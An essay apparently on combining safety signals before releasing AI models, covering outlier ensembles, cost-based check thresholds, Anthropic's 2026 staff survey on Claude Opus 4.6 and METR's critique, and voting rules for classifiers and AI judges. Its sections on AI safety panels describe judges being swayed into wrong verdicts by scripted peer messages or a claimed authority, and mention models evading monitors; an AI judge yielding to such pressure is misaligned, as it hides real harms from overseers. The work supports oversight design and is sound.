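### What happened with real detectors

Computer scientists face the same choice when they combine outlier detectors, programs that look for unusual records such as fraudulent card payments. *Model Combination*, a documentation page for the software library PyOD, recommends combining several detectors, for example by averaging, because single detectors are unstable. Aggarwal argued in a 2013 keynote talk, *Outlier Ensembles*, that averaging can seriously harm the results. Outliers are rare and often hard to find, so most detectors may miss a given one, and their ordinary scores then outweigh those of the few that found it.

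The usual objection to taking the maximum score is that, with many detectors, some will give high scores by luck. Aggarwal replied that luck affects every record equally and outlier scores are only relative, so the ranking stays sound. This answers the objection for a developer deciding which of 10,000 conversations to read first. But a developer judging a single update has nothing to rank it against, so the threshold has to allow for luck. In both cases the detectors need a common scale, or the maximum will mostly come from whichever detector tends to give large numbers.

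Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *LSCP*, compared the rules on 20 public datasets, including medical records, satellite images and spam. They used 50 versions of one detector, the local outlier factor, which looks for points in emptier surroundings than their neighbours. The versions differed in how many neighbours they considered, typically between 5 and 200. Besides the average and the maximum, the researchers tried two compromises, splitting the 50 detectors into five groups of ten:

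- The average of maxima takes the highest score in each group and averages the five results.
- The maximum of averages takes the average score in each group and keeps the highest.

One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores above a randomly chosen normal record. Guessing gives 0.5. The maximum beat the average on 11 datasets and lost on nine. The mean scores over all 20 were almost the same: 0.772 for both the average and the maximum, 0.774 for the maximum of averages and 0.776 for the average of maxima. The gap could be large on single datasets. On one, the maximum scored 0.64 and the average 0.51; on another, the maximum scored 0.66 and the average 0.74.

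If Aggarwal is right, the maximum should do best where outliers are rare. The results fit this, since the maximum won on eight of the ten datasets where outliers made up less than 9% of the records and on three of the other ten. Twenty datasets are too few to settle the matter, and the pattern appeared only when the results were sorted afterwards. But harmful behaviour in a released model should be much rarer than 9%, so the datasets with few outliers are the more relevant ones.

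Zhao and colleagues use Aggarwal and Sathe's 2015 theory to explain the strengths of each rule. Averaging reduces variance, the part of the error that comes from unstable detectors, but it also includes detectors that are bad at the task. The maximum can pick out the one detector that suits a record, but it increases variance. Taking maxima first and then averaging them removes some of that variance. The reverse order helps less because averaging first weakens the signal. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the average of maxima beat the plain maximum on 15 of the 20 datasets.

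Neither compromise would make the lone 4 stand out. If a developer divides the 100 sources into ten groups of ten, noise alone makes the highest score in each group about 1.5. Replacing one of those with a 4 raises the average of the ten maxima by about 0.25, well within its normal variation. If the developer instead takes the maximum of the group averages, the 4 raises its group's average by only 0.4, while the highest of ten harmless group averages is typically about 0.5. The compromises improve a ranking when several detectors in a pool are good at finding the same outlier, but a trigger for a single source has to use that source's own score.

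### Paying for a check

Even a score that noise rarely produces justifies acting only if the action is worth its cost. Under the same rule as before, the lowest probability that justifies an action is its cost divided by the loss it would avert. If that loss is $50 million, the threshold is 0.02% for a check that costs $10,000 and 10% for halting the release at a cost of $5 million.

Someone who thinks a warning has a 1% chance of being right should therefore check it but not halt. Either action would save $500,000 on average, but a check costs $10,000 and a halt costs $5 million. Checking 100 such warnings would cost $1 million and, on average, avert one loss of $50 million. The 99 checks that found nothing would still have been good decisions.

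The 1% depends on the base rate of faults as well as the z-score. A 0.3% chance that noise would produce a 4 does not mean a 99.7% chance that something is wrong. Suppose one update in 10,000 has a serious fault, and such a fault pushes some source to 4 or more a third of the time. Among 100,000 updates, about three faulty ones and 316 harmless ones would then reach 4, so about 1% of these alarms would indicate a serious fault.

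The same arithmetic shows where to set the trigger. Suppose a fault produces a highest score between 3 and 4 one sixth of the time. Noise does so on about 12% of harmless updates, so only about 0.014% of these scores come from a real fault. That is below the 0.02% needed to justify a $10,000 check. In this example, a trigger at 4 is worthwhile, but one at 3 is too sensitive. The trigger should be lower if the check is cheaper or the fault is more common. A conventional significance level such as 5% doesn't account for the cost of the check or how common the fault is.

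These figures assume that the check always finds the fault and that fixing it costs nothing. If the check finds only half of the real faults, and the developer must spend the $5 million on a halt when it finds one, the threshold rises from 0.02% to about 0.04%, which hardly changes the decision.

Doctors face a similar choice between doing nothing, ordering a test and starting treatment. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for this choice. A doctor should leave the patient alone if the probability of disease is below the lower one, called the testing threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The upper threshold is about 18% for the developer whose check finds half of all faults. When the probability of a fault is between 10% and 18%, halting at once is better than releasing,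 but checking first is better than either. A perfect, quick check would be worth running first on almost any suspicion short of certainty.

In models of this type, which Pauker and Kassirer formalised, a test is either positive or negative and has fixed accuracy. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that this assumption leads to too little testing when the test gives a graded result. A doctor can then set the cut-off according to how likely the disease seemed beforehand, which makes the test more useful than one with a fixed cut-off. Many checks on AI models also give graded results, such as the share of a fixed set of bad ideas that a model praises, so developers who use fixed pass marks may undervalue these checks.

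### When the sources are related or the scale is wrong

The calculations so far assumed independent sources. Shared errors affect the sum far more than the maximum. If every pair among the 100 sources has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 10 to 33. A hundred scores of 0.4 then give a combined score of 1.2 instead of 4, which noise would produce about 11% of the time. The chance that the highest score reaches 4 cannot exceed 100 times the chance for one source, or 0.3%, however closely the sources are related. The theory for higher criticism is less complete. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025), which sets out to derive how the statistic behaves when the data are dependent, calls this behavior "largely an open question".

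The maximum has a different weakness: it depends on the extreme end of the curve, where real data often depart from the normal shape. If the sources' scores follow a curve with heavier tails (the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, on the same scale), the chance that at least one of 100 harmless readings reaches 4 is about 16% instead of 0.3%. Using the sources' actual records instead of the theoretical curve fixes this. In their review, Donoho and Jin tested for differences between two types of leukaemia across 3,571 genes. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal scores, but about 0.01, or 200 times as large, when they estimated it by repeatedly shuffling the real data. They would have rejected chance either way, but a trigger set from the first figure would go off far more often than its designer expected.

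Records solve the problem for classifiers, which produce thousands of readings a day, but not for people. Suppose that a tester has reviewed 19 harmless updates and is more worried by the twentieth than by any of them. That would happen by chance one time in 20. Twenty readings are too few to identify a one-in-32,000 event, and among 100 testers with such short records, at least one would almost always be at a personal high. The decision to check a person's warning has to depend instead on what the person saw and whether others can reproduce it.

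### Probabilities that somebody made up

A sceptic can object that the 1% is invented. Nobody has a record of 10,000 similar updates, and people cannot reliably tell a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-10,000 risk. Testing the accuracy of someone who says "one in 5,000" would take about 15,000 comparable cases just to expect three events. A manager who wants to skip a check, or a worried employee who wants one, can choose a number on whichever side of the threshold suits them.

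The objection is correct about the precision, but the decision may not need much. In the example, any probability between 0.04% and 10% leads to the same choice, to check but not yet halt. Two colleagues who say 0.1% and 5% can therefore agree on what to do, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 50. The size of the loss is just as uncertain and can be tested the same way. If the loss is $5 million instead of $50 million, the basic threshold for a check is 0.2%, and if it is $500 million, the threshold is 0.002%. A 1% belief justifies the check in both cases. The decision to halt is much more sensitive to the size of the loss, because its threshold moves from 100% to 1% over the same range. So made-up numbers are often good enough for deciding whether to check, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to halt.

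This works only when the whole plausible range is on one side of the threshold. If the estimates run from 0.001% to 1% and the threshold falls between them, whoever picks the number makes the decision. A trigger fixed in advance gives that person less discretion, since people can agree that "a score of 4 gets a check" more easily than they can agree, on the evening before a launch, how probable a particular disaster is.

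### Losses so large that every alarm passes

Suppose somebody warns that an update could contribute to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The $10,000 check is then worth its cost if the warning has at least a one in a billion chance of being right, and the $5 million halt is worth its cost at one in two million. Few warnings are so implausible that anyone could confidently assign them lower probabilities than these, so the rule approves nearly every check and nearly every halt. It also rewards exaggeration, since doubling the claimed loss halves the probability needed to justify a check or halt. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates this problem with a mugger who has no weapon but gets Pascal's wallet by promising a large enough reward.

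For checks, much of the trouble disappears once the cost of a check includes the other checks the same people could have made. If 1,000 warnings pass the threshold and the staff can investigate only 20, checking one means leaving another unchecked, which may cost far more than $10,000. So the staff have to rank the warnings. If most of them mention the same catastrophe, the $10 trillion cancels out, and the ranking depends on how likely each warning is to be right and how likely a check is to show whether it is. A tester with a transcript of the model evading its monitor ranks above someone who only points out that it might.

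A warning could still go to the top of that list just by claiming an enormous loss. The size of a claimed loss is no evidence for it, and people can invent large losses as easily as small ones. Unless some specific observation supports the larger claim, its probability should fall as the claimed loss grows. If a loss ten times larger is 20 times less likely, it deserves less attention. But the probability isn't guaranteed to fall that fast, and for some real dangers it doesn't.

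Halts can also have disastrous effects of their own. The update may repair a security flaw or replace a more dangerous version. Anyone who counts one-in-a-million catastrophes from releasing the update must also count those from halting it, and nobody can say which risk is larger. A check largely avoids this problem because it leaves both options open. But a 5% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion is an ordinary large risk, and the rule still correctly requires a halt.

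A simpler defence is to ignore any risk with a probability below a fixed floor, say one in 10,000. This stops the mugger, but applying the floor to each warning separately can hide a serious combined risk. If a developer dismisses 1,000 independent risks of one in 20,000 each, the chance that at least one happens is about 5%. Anyone who uses a floor should therefore periodically add up the dismissed risks and apply the floor to groups of similar warnings as well as to single ones.

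## Collecting judgments before they influence one another

A trigger for a single high score works only if somebody records the score. A tester who privately thinks an update deserves a 9 may write down a 3 after hearing that four colleagues saw nothing wrong, and no aggregation rule can recover the 9. A warning can also be lost because the form has no answer that expresses it, or because several people each know part of a problem and nobody combines what they know. A staff survey at Anthropic in early 2026 is a useful case because the company published both the first answers and the final result.

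### The survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy required the company to judge whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic watches for this ability because models that do AI research could speed up progress until nobody can assess the risks in time. If a model has it, Anthropic must write a detailed case explaining what could happen if the model pursued harmful goals of its own, and how it has reduced that risk.

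Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, so they could no longer settle whether it could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, that it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, with a probability above 50%, if engineers improved its tools and its scaffolding (the software that runs the model and manages its work). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic noted that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do.

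Eleven of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely. Three thought it likely within three months, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these five had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about it on reflection.

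Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gave the result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, stated that no participant thought the model had reached the threshold. It referred readers to the system card but did not mention that five people had first answered otherwise. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The threshold is very demanding, and a busy employee could easily take "replace a researcher" to mean "do most of a researcher's short tasks". Anthropic also acknowledged its doubts in the system card, calling the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and noting that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding. One programming task gave that view some support: the model made a piece of code 190 times faster with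 the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic did look further, in a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, but it did so because it had promised a report for any model more capable than Opus 4.5, not because of the five answers.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would matter, so outsiders cannot tell whether five would have been enough. The company expected a model over the threshold to receive many, from most or all parts of the company. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, published soon after the release, asked how many would have forced the company to act, and whether the follow-up amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes.

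### METR's objections

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed this part of the risk report and saw the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an error in the count, which is that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR's original review, which it summarised in May, described the error as counting a missing response as a negative one. METR thought it more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. It dropped the point from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

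The summary turned a missing answer into a reassuring one. This affected one person in 16, but that person was among only five who had given a warning. An organisation that counts every unclear answer as "no" is most likely to lose minority warnings when they are badly expressed, as new ones often are.

METR rated both the miscount and the coarse answer options as significant issues. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who each thought it was 0.1%. Only the second group would support a rating of "very low". *Claude Opus 4.6* makes the related argument that even a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold should count as having crossed it. Whether it should depends on what the threshold requires. A 10% chance would be a weak reason to withdraw a model, but it could easily justify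 writing an extra risk case, which is much less burdensome.

The wording may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Staff saw ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards Anthropic was considering, in the survey's title, and read in its first line that their answers were a main input on ruling that level in or out. A label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR suspected that the title and opening would make some staff more inclined to rule ASL-4 out, but it considered this a minor issue and did not think it improper to tell people the survey's purpose.

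METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. Employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, though the summaries METR received gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. But even a friendly follow-up can only lower the number of yes answers, never raise it, if it includes only the people who said yes. Suppose that one in five answers, whether yes or no, rests on a misunderstanding that a conversation would clear up. Talking only to the five people who said yes would change one answer and leave four yes answers. Talking to all 16 would also change about two of the 11 no answers, for a total of about six yes answers.

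Anthropic had a reason to call these people, since several of their answers were inconsistent, but it could have checked everyone's answers the same way. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, so a neutral rule would also have selected anyone who answered "unlikely" but reported a very large gain.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Given METR's findings, the five employees were probably wrong, at least in their first answers. But the same method could have produced the same "none" even if one of them had been right.

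### The next survey and what replaced it

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as had happened before, but published them without holding one.

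| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answer: already possible | 2 | 1 |
| First answer: likely, or a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Follow-up | Only the five above | None |
| Result in the summary | None | The first answers |

The first answers barely differ, at 31% and 28%, while the two summaries show a jump from none to five. Mythos Preview was the stronger model by Anthropic's own measures, so the similar first answers could mean that the survey was poor at detecting changes in ability. They may also be a coincidence, because both groups were small and the questions and people were not quite the same. Nobody could have noticed the similarity if Anthropic had published only the final result for Opus 4.6.

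The survey also mattered less this time. Anthropic relied mainly on its own heavy use of the model, as assessed by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the safety policy. It conceded that the basis for such a judgment is hard to explain to outsiders. Its follow-up was again one-sided in one respect. Anthropic investigated each of several staff claims that the model had achieved a major research result by itself, and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. It acknowledged that checking only positive claims creates some selection bias. A balanced check would also have required looking for work by the model that staff had undervalued.

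The AI research sections of the next two major cards include no staff survey. For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic relied on daily use, an index that combines many benchmark scores, and internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research, most of which it kept private. It illustrated the model's limits with mistakes from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 of them, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. Anthropic found these mistakes by having Claude search for errors, including ones that no competent employee would make. Such a search cannot find sessions in which the model outperformed a researcher, although Anthropic also described a few typical sessions, most of them successful. For Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic again cited extensive use, the index and its internal measures.

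Daily use by a whole company is probably better evidence than 16 answers to one question. But a summary of that experience doesn't record individual disagreement, whereas even a flawed survey produced a count. Staff continued to disagree. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August 2026 risk report, the decision to raise one risk level was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. That description shows that a minority existed, but only a record of first answers would show how large it was and what its members had noticed.

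### Six AI reviewers and a shared message

AI judges can also influence one another, and they are much easier to run experiments on. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (August 2026) tested six fairly small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on items from six safety datasets. Each model first judged alone whether an item was safe or unsafe, then judged it again after reading one added message.

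In the main condition, the message contained the opinions of six peers who all gave the wrong label. The peers did not exist, and Hu and Qu had simply written lines for them, such as "My current choice is A". In the control condition, each of the six peers declined to comment. The researchers then combined the models' verdicts by majority vote, so that the panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did. These were the false alarm rates on harmless items:

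| Condition | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six peers wrongly said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone but unsafe after reading the message.

When the models judged alone, voting reduced false alarms, but only partly, because the models tended to wrongly flag the same harmless items. If their errors had been independent, the panel would have been wrong only about 9% of the time. After the wrong message, voting increased false alarms, because a majority vote exaggerates whatever most of its members do. If six models each flagged 87.5% of harmless items independently, at least four would flag a given one about 97% of the time. The actual figure reached 100% because some of the models flagged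 nearly everything.

The result with silent peers is relevant to the Opus 4.6 survey. The panel's false alarms doubled when the models judged the items again alongside six named peers who offered no opinion. The experiment can't separate the effect of asking again from the effect of the six names, and people may react differently from small language models. Still, the result is a reason to ask a second question of everyone or no one, because asking again may itself change the answers.

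In this experiment, pressure mostly pushed models toward "unsafe" verdicts. When the message contradicted their verdict, models that had said "safe" switched about 75% of the time, while those that had said "unsafe" switched only about 17% of the time. The wrong message therefore raised the panel's misses only slightly, from 6.3% to 7.7% of harmful items. The minority signal most likely to disappear was a lone "safe", similar to INR's doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme, so a safeguard that protects only lone warnings would miss it.

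The direction of the pressure depended on who was speaking. When Hu and Qu replaced the six peers with one supposed senior authority who called a harmful item safe, one model dropped its correct warning 99% of the time and another did so 76% of the time. Two more did so in about a third of cases, and the last two never did.

Hu and Qu tried several follow-up instructions on one of the models, but the best, which told it to think independently, recovered only 44% of the changed verdicts. Newer models were not reliably more resistant. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini changed between 8% and 20% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset, while the newer GPT-5.4 mini changed between 12% and 58%.

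These percentages will not carry over to other panels. The messages were scripted, the models never held a real discussion, and the six main models are much weaker than those leading developers use in late 2026. But any developer can run the same test on its own AI judges by comparing their verdicts with and without the material they normally share. Hu and Qu suggest giving each model a separate context, or discounting votes that change sharply after the models see shared material. They did not test either remedy, but the first removes the shared message that caused the problem.

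### Facts that only one person knows

Even when people judge separately, their votes can hide warnings. Suppose four testers all know the same three reassuring facts about an update, and each has also seen one fault that the others missed. Each weighs three good signs against one bad one and votes to release. The votes are honest, independent and unanimous, even though the testers have found four faults between them. Testers therefore have to report what they saw as well as how they vote.

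Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best when all the facts were considered. When every student received all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the facts so that each student knew only some of the best candidate's strengths. These groups could have put all the facts together by talking, but only 18% chose the best candidate.

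Simple probability explains part of the failure. Suppose each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76), while a fact that only one knows will come up 30% of the time. In a group of 16, a fact that everyone knows will come up 99.7% of the time, but a fact that only one person knows will still come up 30% of the time, so adding people increases the advantage of shared facts. Members also arrive with a preference based on the facts they share, and hearing those facts again makes them more confident in it.

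In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups discussed far more shared than unshared information, and those facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which every member had all the facts. Most of the studies used short laboratory tasks with a known solution. A safety team has more time and can ask for more tests, but it has no known answer to check its judgment against and may not realise that information is missing.

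Groups of AI agents have similar trouble. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the experiment into a test called HiddenBench, which has 65 tasks, some of them from earlier studies of people. Each agent receives the shared facts plus some that no other agent has, makes a choice, discusses the problem and chooses again. A good task is one that agents usually solve with all the facts (for example, at least 80% of the time) but rarely solve with only their own share (at most 20%). If the group still fails after the discussion, the cause is probably not a lack of individual ability. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on managing discussions between agents, describes groups of language models as reproducing many of the human failures. A developer therefore cannot assume that several AI judges will find a hidden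 fault simply by discussing the case.

### A procedure for collecting judgments

Separate voting protects people from one another's opinions, while discussion gives them one another's facts. A safety team needs both, in that order:

1. **Fix the question first.** The organiser writes it in neutral terms, chooses who will answer, and records how long each person has used the model and with what access. The organiser also states what pattern of answers will start a check.
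2. **Collect first answers separately and in writing.** Nobody sees a colleague's answer or a summary of the test results beforehand. Each person gives a judgment and describes what they observed, especially anything that others may not have seen. Each AI judge works in its own context.
3. **Ask for a percentage.** METR recommended allowing any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.
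4. **Share the observations, then follow up with everyone.** The organiser circulates every observation without names or a count of votes, and puts the same written questions to all respondents, whatever they first answered.
5. **Collect final answers.** Anyone who changes a judgment explains why in a sentence or two. If somebody doesn't answer, the organiser records a missing answer.
6. **Publish both sets.** Readers can then see how far people moved, in which direction and for what reasons.

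The procedure is similar to the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In a common version, the organisers tell participants where the middle half of the answers lies and ask those outside that range to justify their answers. This puts extra pressure on the people most likely to be giving a minority warning. Organisers can avoid this by not reporting how many people gave each answer and by asking everyone to justify theirs.

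Percentages will not make the answers accurate, and METR doubts that people judge AI's effect on programmers' productivity well, based on its own trials. But even rough percentages can be enough to decide whether to run a check, and they make the follow-up more informative. On Anthropic's form, someone who moved from 60% to 45% and someone who moved from 60% to 1% would both have changed from "likely" to "unlikely". The percentages show that the first person still has a serious concern, while the second had probably misunderstood the question.

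In the Opus 4.6 survey, 11 people first answered "unlikely", three "likely" and two "already possible". After Anthropic spoke to the last five, 15 people answered "unlikely" and one had not directly answered. Speaking to all 16 would have taken 11 more short conversations, and one more sentence reporting this sequence would have made the summary accurate.

People may answer more cautiously if they expect their first answers to be published. In a group of 16, colleagues may also guess who gave an unusual answer. The organiser can reduce these risks by publishing only the spread of answers and by keeping names from the managers who will decide on the launch. Somebody still needs to know who gave each answer, so that they can ask the only person who answered 90%, for example, what that person saw.

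## Combining the votes of classifiers and AI judges

When a developer runs each classifier and AI judge in its own context, their verdicts don't influence one another. The developer still has to combine them into one decision, perhaps a million times a day, and nobody can hold a follow-up conversation each time. The aggregation rule therefore almost entirely determines what happens to a lone warning.

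### One specialist among five classifiers

Suppose five classifiers screen a million conversations, 100 of which contain a rare harm, such as a request in chemists' shorthand for a chemical weapon. One classifier specialises in this harm and catches 90% of cases, while the other four catch 5% each. Every classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful conversations caught (of 100) | False alarms |
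|---|---|---|
| Majority (three flags of five) | 1.3 | 10 |
| Minority veto (two flags) | 17 | 980 |
| Specialist alone | 90 | 10,000 |
| Any one flag | 92 | 49,000 |

The majority vote catches so little because at least two of the other four must usually agree with the specialist, which happens only 1.4% of the time. Requiring only two flags helps less than one might expect, because a second classifier rarely flags this harm. Accepting any flag catches two more harmful conversations than the specialist does alone, but it also raises 39,000 more false alarms.

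Those extra flags add almost no useful evidence. The specialist is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, while each of the other classifiers is only five times as likely to do so. The lack of a flag from the specialist is also evidence that a conversation is harmless. If only one of the other classifiers flags a conversation, it is less than half as likely to be harmful as one picked at random.

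A specialist override accepts a single classifier's flag, but only for the type of harm that classifier specializes in. It works best in this example, though false alarms increase with the number of specialists. Suppose there are five types of harm, each with its own specialist, and every classifier gives a separate verdict on each type with a 1% false alarm rate. The five overrides then produce about 49,000 false alarms, compared with about 222,000 if any classifier's flag on any type were accepted.

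The override also depends on somebody knowing which classifier is the specialist. When a new kind of harm appears, one of the five may be good at spotting it, but no rule will give its flag priority.

### What majority voting does well

Majority voting is good at removing random errors. In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 20 language models multiple-choice questions about law and safety and took each model's most frequent answer. This raised the average accuracy of 18 of them. GPT-4o gained only 0.8 percentage points and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied most from one attempt to the next, gained the most. Vicuna-13B, which was right only about 30% of the time, lost 0.6 points, because voting selects a model's most common answer whether or not it is correct.

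All these votes came from one model at a time and so shared its blind spots. Panels of different models often share blind spots too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation *ρ* of 0.39. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

which gives about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the items, about 5%, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be worth about 2.5.

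The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when they were unanimous. A nine-to-one vote for "safe" is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Treating votes as independent also affects statistical tests. When the researchers compared two sets of responses and counted every vote as a separate observation, 79% of their samples showed a significant difference. When they counted each pair of responses once, 52% did.

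### When any flag is enough

Some current systems adopt the strictest verdict. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes safeguards for groups of AI agents. Each safeguard can allow an action, ask the agent to reconsider, ask the user to confirm, or block the action. If the safeguards disagree, the system applies the most restrictive response. This rule is predictable and doesn't need another model to settle disagreements. The range of responses also makes a lone warning less disruptive, since a safeguard can respond to a mild concern by asking the agent to reconsider instead of blocking the action.

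The rule produces many more false alarms when every source can only refuse. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. When the defences ran separately, 60% of a set of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. When all seven ran together, they refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no defence had refused by itself. Two of the defences alter the prompt or the model's instructions, and the others then react to the altered version. On another sample of harmless prompts, the combined system refused 398 of 400.

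Five of the seven defences did not reduce the success of attacks when used alone. A developer who acts on a flag from any source should therefore drop sources that catch nothing, and measure false alarms on the combined system rather than adding up the separate results for each source.

### A veto for four judges out of 14

A minority veto is a compromise that lets a set number of sources, fewer than half, reject an item. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Beyond Consensus*, using feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote the feedback and then judged every piece as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it was wrong or referred to code the student had not written.

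The AI judges accepted feedback too readily. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers used each rule for combining votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, then scored the rule by its largest error across the six labelled models.

| Rule | Largest error | Invalid feedback caught |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4.8% | 19.2% |
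| Veto by any four of the 14 | 2.8% | 30.9% |

These figures come from repaired data. Before the repair, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges had not followed the required format, and the majority rule's largest error was 14.8%. The majority rule needed eight votes for "valid", so each missing vote counted against the feedback. The veto counts only explicit rejections, so missing votes hardly affected it. That was an advantage here, where most feedback was valid. In safety screening, a judge that crashed would count as having no objection, much like the unanswered question in Anthropic's staff survey.

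The 2.8% figure also makes the veto look better at finding bad feedback than it is. The veto passed 69% of the invalid feedback and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would reject about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones. The total of 65 rejections is close to the 75 invalid pieces, so the estimated share is nearly right even though most of the rejections are mistakes. A developer can accept errors that cancel when measuring how often a model fails, but not when trying to stop a particular harmful reply.

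A different threshold would not solve this. All 14 judges accepted the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it without also rejecting valid feedback that no judge objected to. Only about 58% of the valid feedback was accepted by all 14, so letting any one judge reject feedback could have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback. The strictest judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, compared with 30.9% for the veto, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. Many of its correct objections must have failed because fewer than three other judges shared them.

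The study supports a minority veto when judges are too lenient and several of them can detect the same fault. It doesn't show that four votes out of 14 is a good threshold for safety, because the task was code feedback and Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to choose that number. On held-out data with the missing votes left in, they report a maximum error of 4.4% for the veto.

### Correcting the total instead of counting votes

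Their other method estimates how biased each judge is and corrects for it. Let *g* be the share of a model's outputs that are valid, *a* the share of valid outputs that a judge accepts, and *c* the share of invalid outputs that it catches. The judge will then accept a share

*P* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*).

A judge with *a* = 96% and *c* = 25% would accept about 94.4% of the outputs of a model whose true share is 92.5%. Anyone who knows *a* and *c* can work backwards:

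*g* = (*P* + *c* − 1) / (*a* + *c* − 1).

For this judge the denominator is only 0.21, so a one-point error in *P* becomes an error of almost five points in *g*. Using many judges reduces the problem. The researchers fitted the equation to all 14 models and all 14 judges at once, with 196 acceptance rates and 42 unknowns. They penalised solutions that departed from the human labels, most heavily for errors in *c*.

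Without labels, the method's largest error was 15.8%, worse than the repaired majority vote. With human labels for one model, the method matched the best voting rule. With labels for five models, its largest error on the sixth was 1.2%.

The method assumes that a judge is equally good at catching every model's mistakes. A new model may make unfamiliar mistakes that its judges catch less often, in which case *c* would be too high and the estimated number of bad outputs too low. Even a perfect estimate of that number could only correct the rate of harmful replies in a release report, without identifying which lone objections were right.

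### Weights for each type of harm

Developers can also use labelled examples to learn how much each source's verdict on an item should count. In the five-classifier example, the natural weight for a flag is the logarithm of how many times likelier it is on a harmful conversation than on a harmless one, which is 4.5 for the specialist and 1.6 for each of the others. Learning the weights can therefore reveal a specialist that nobody had identified, and it also makes two flags together count for more than one.

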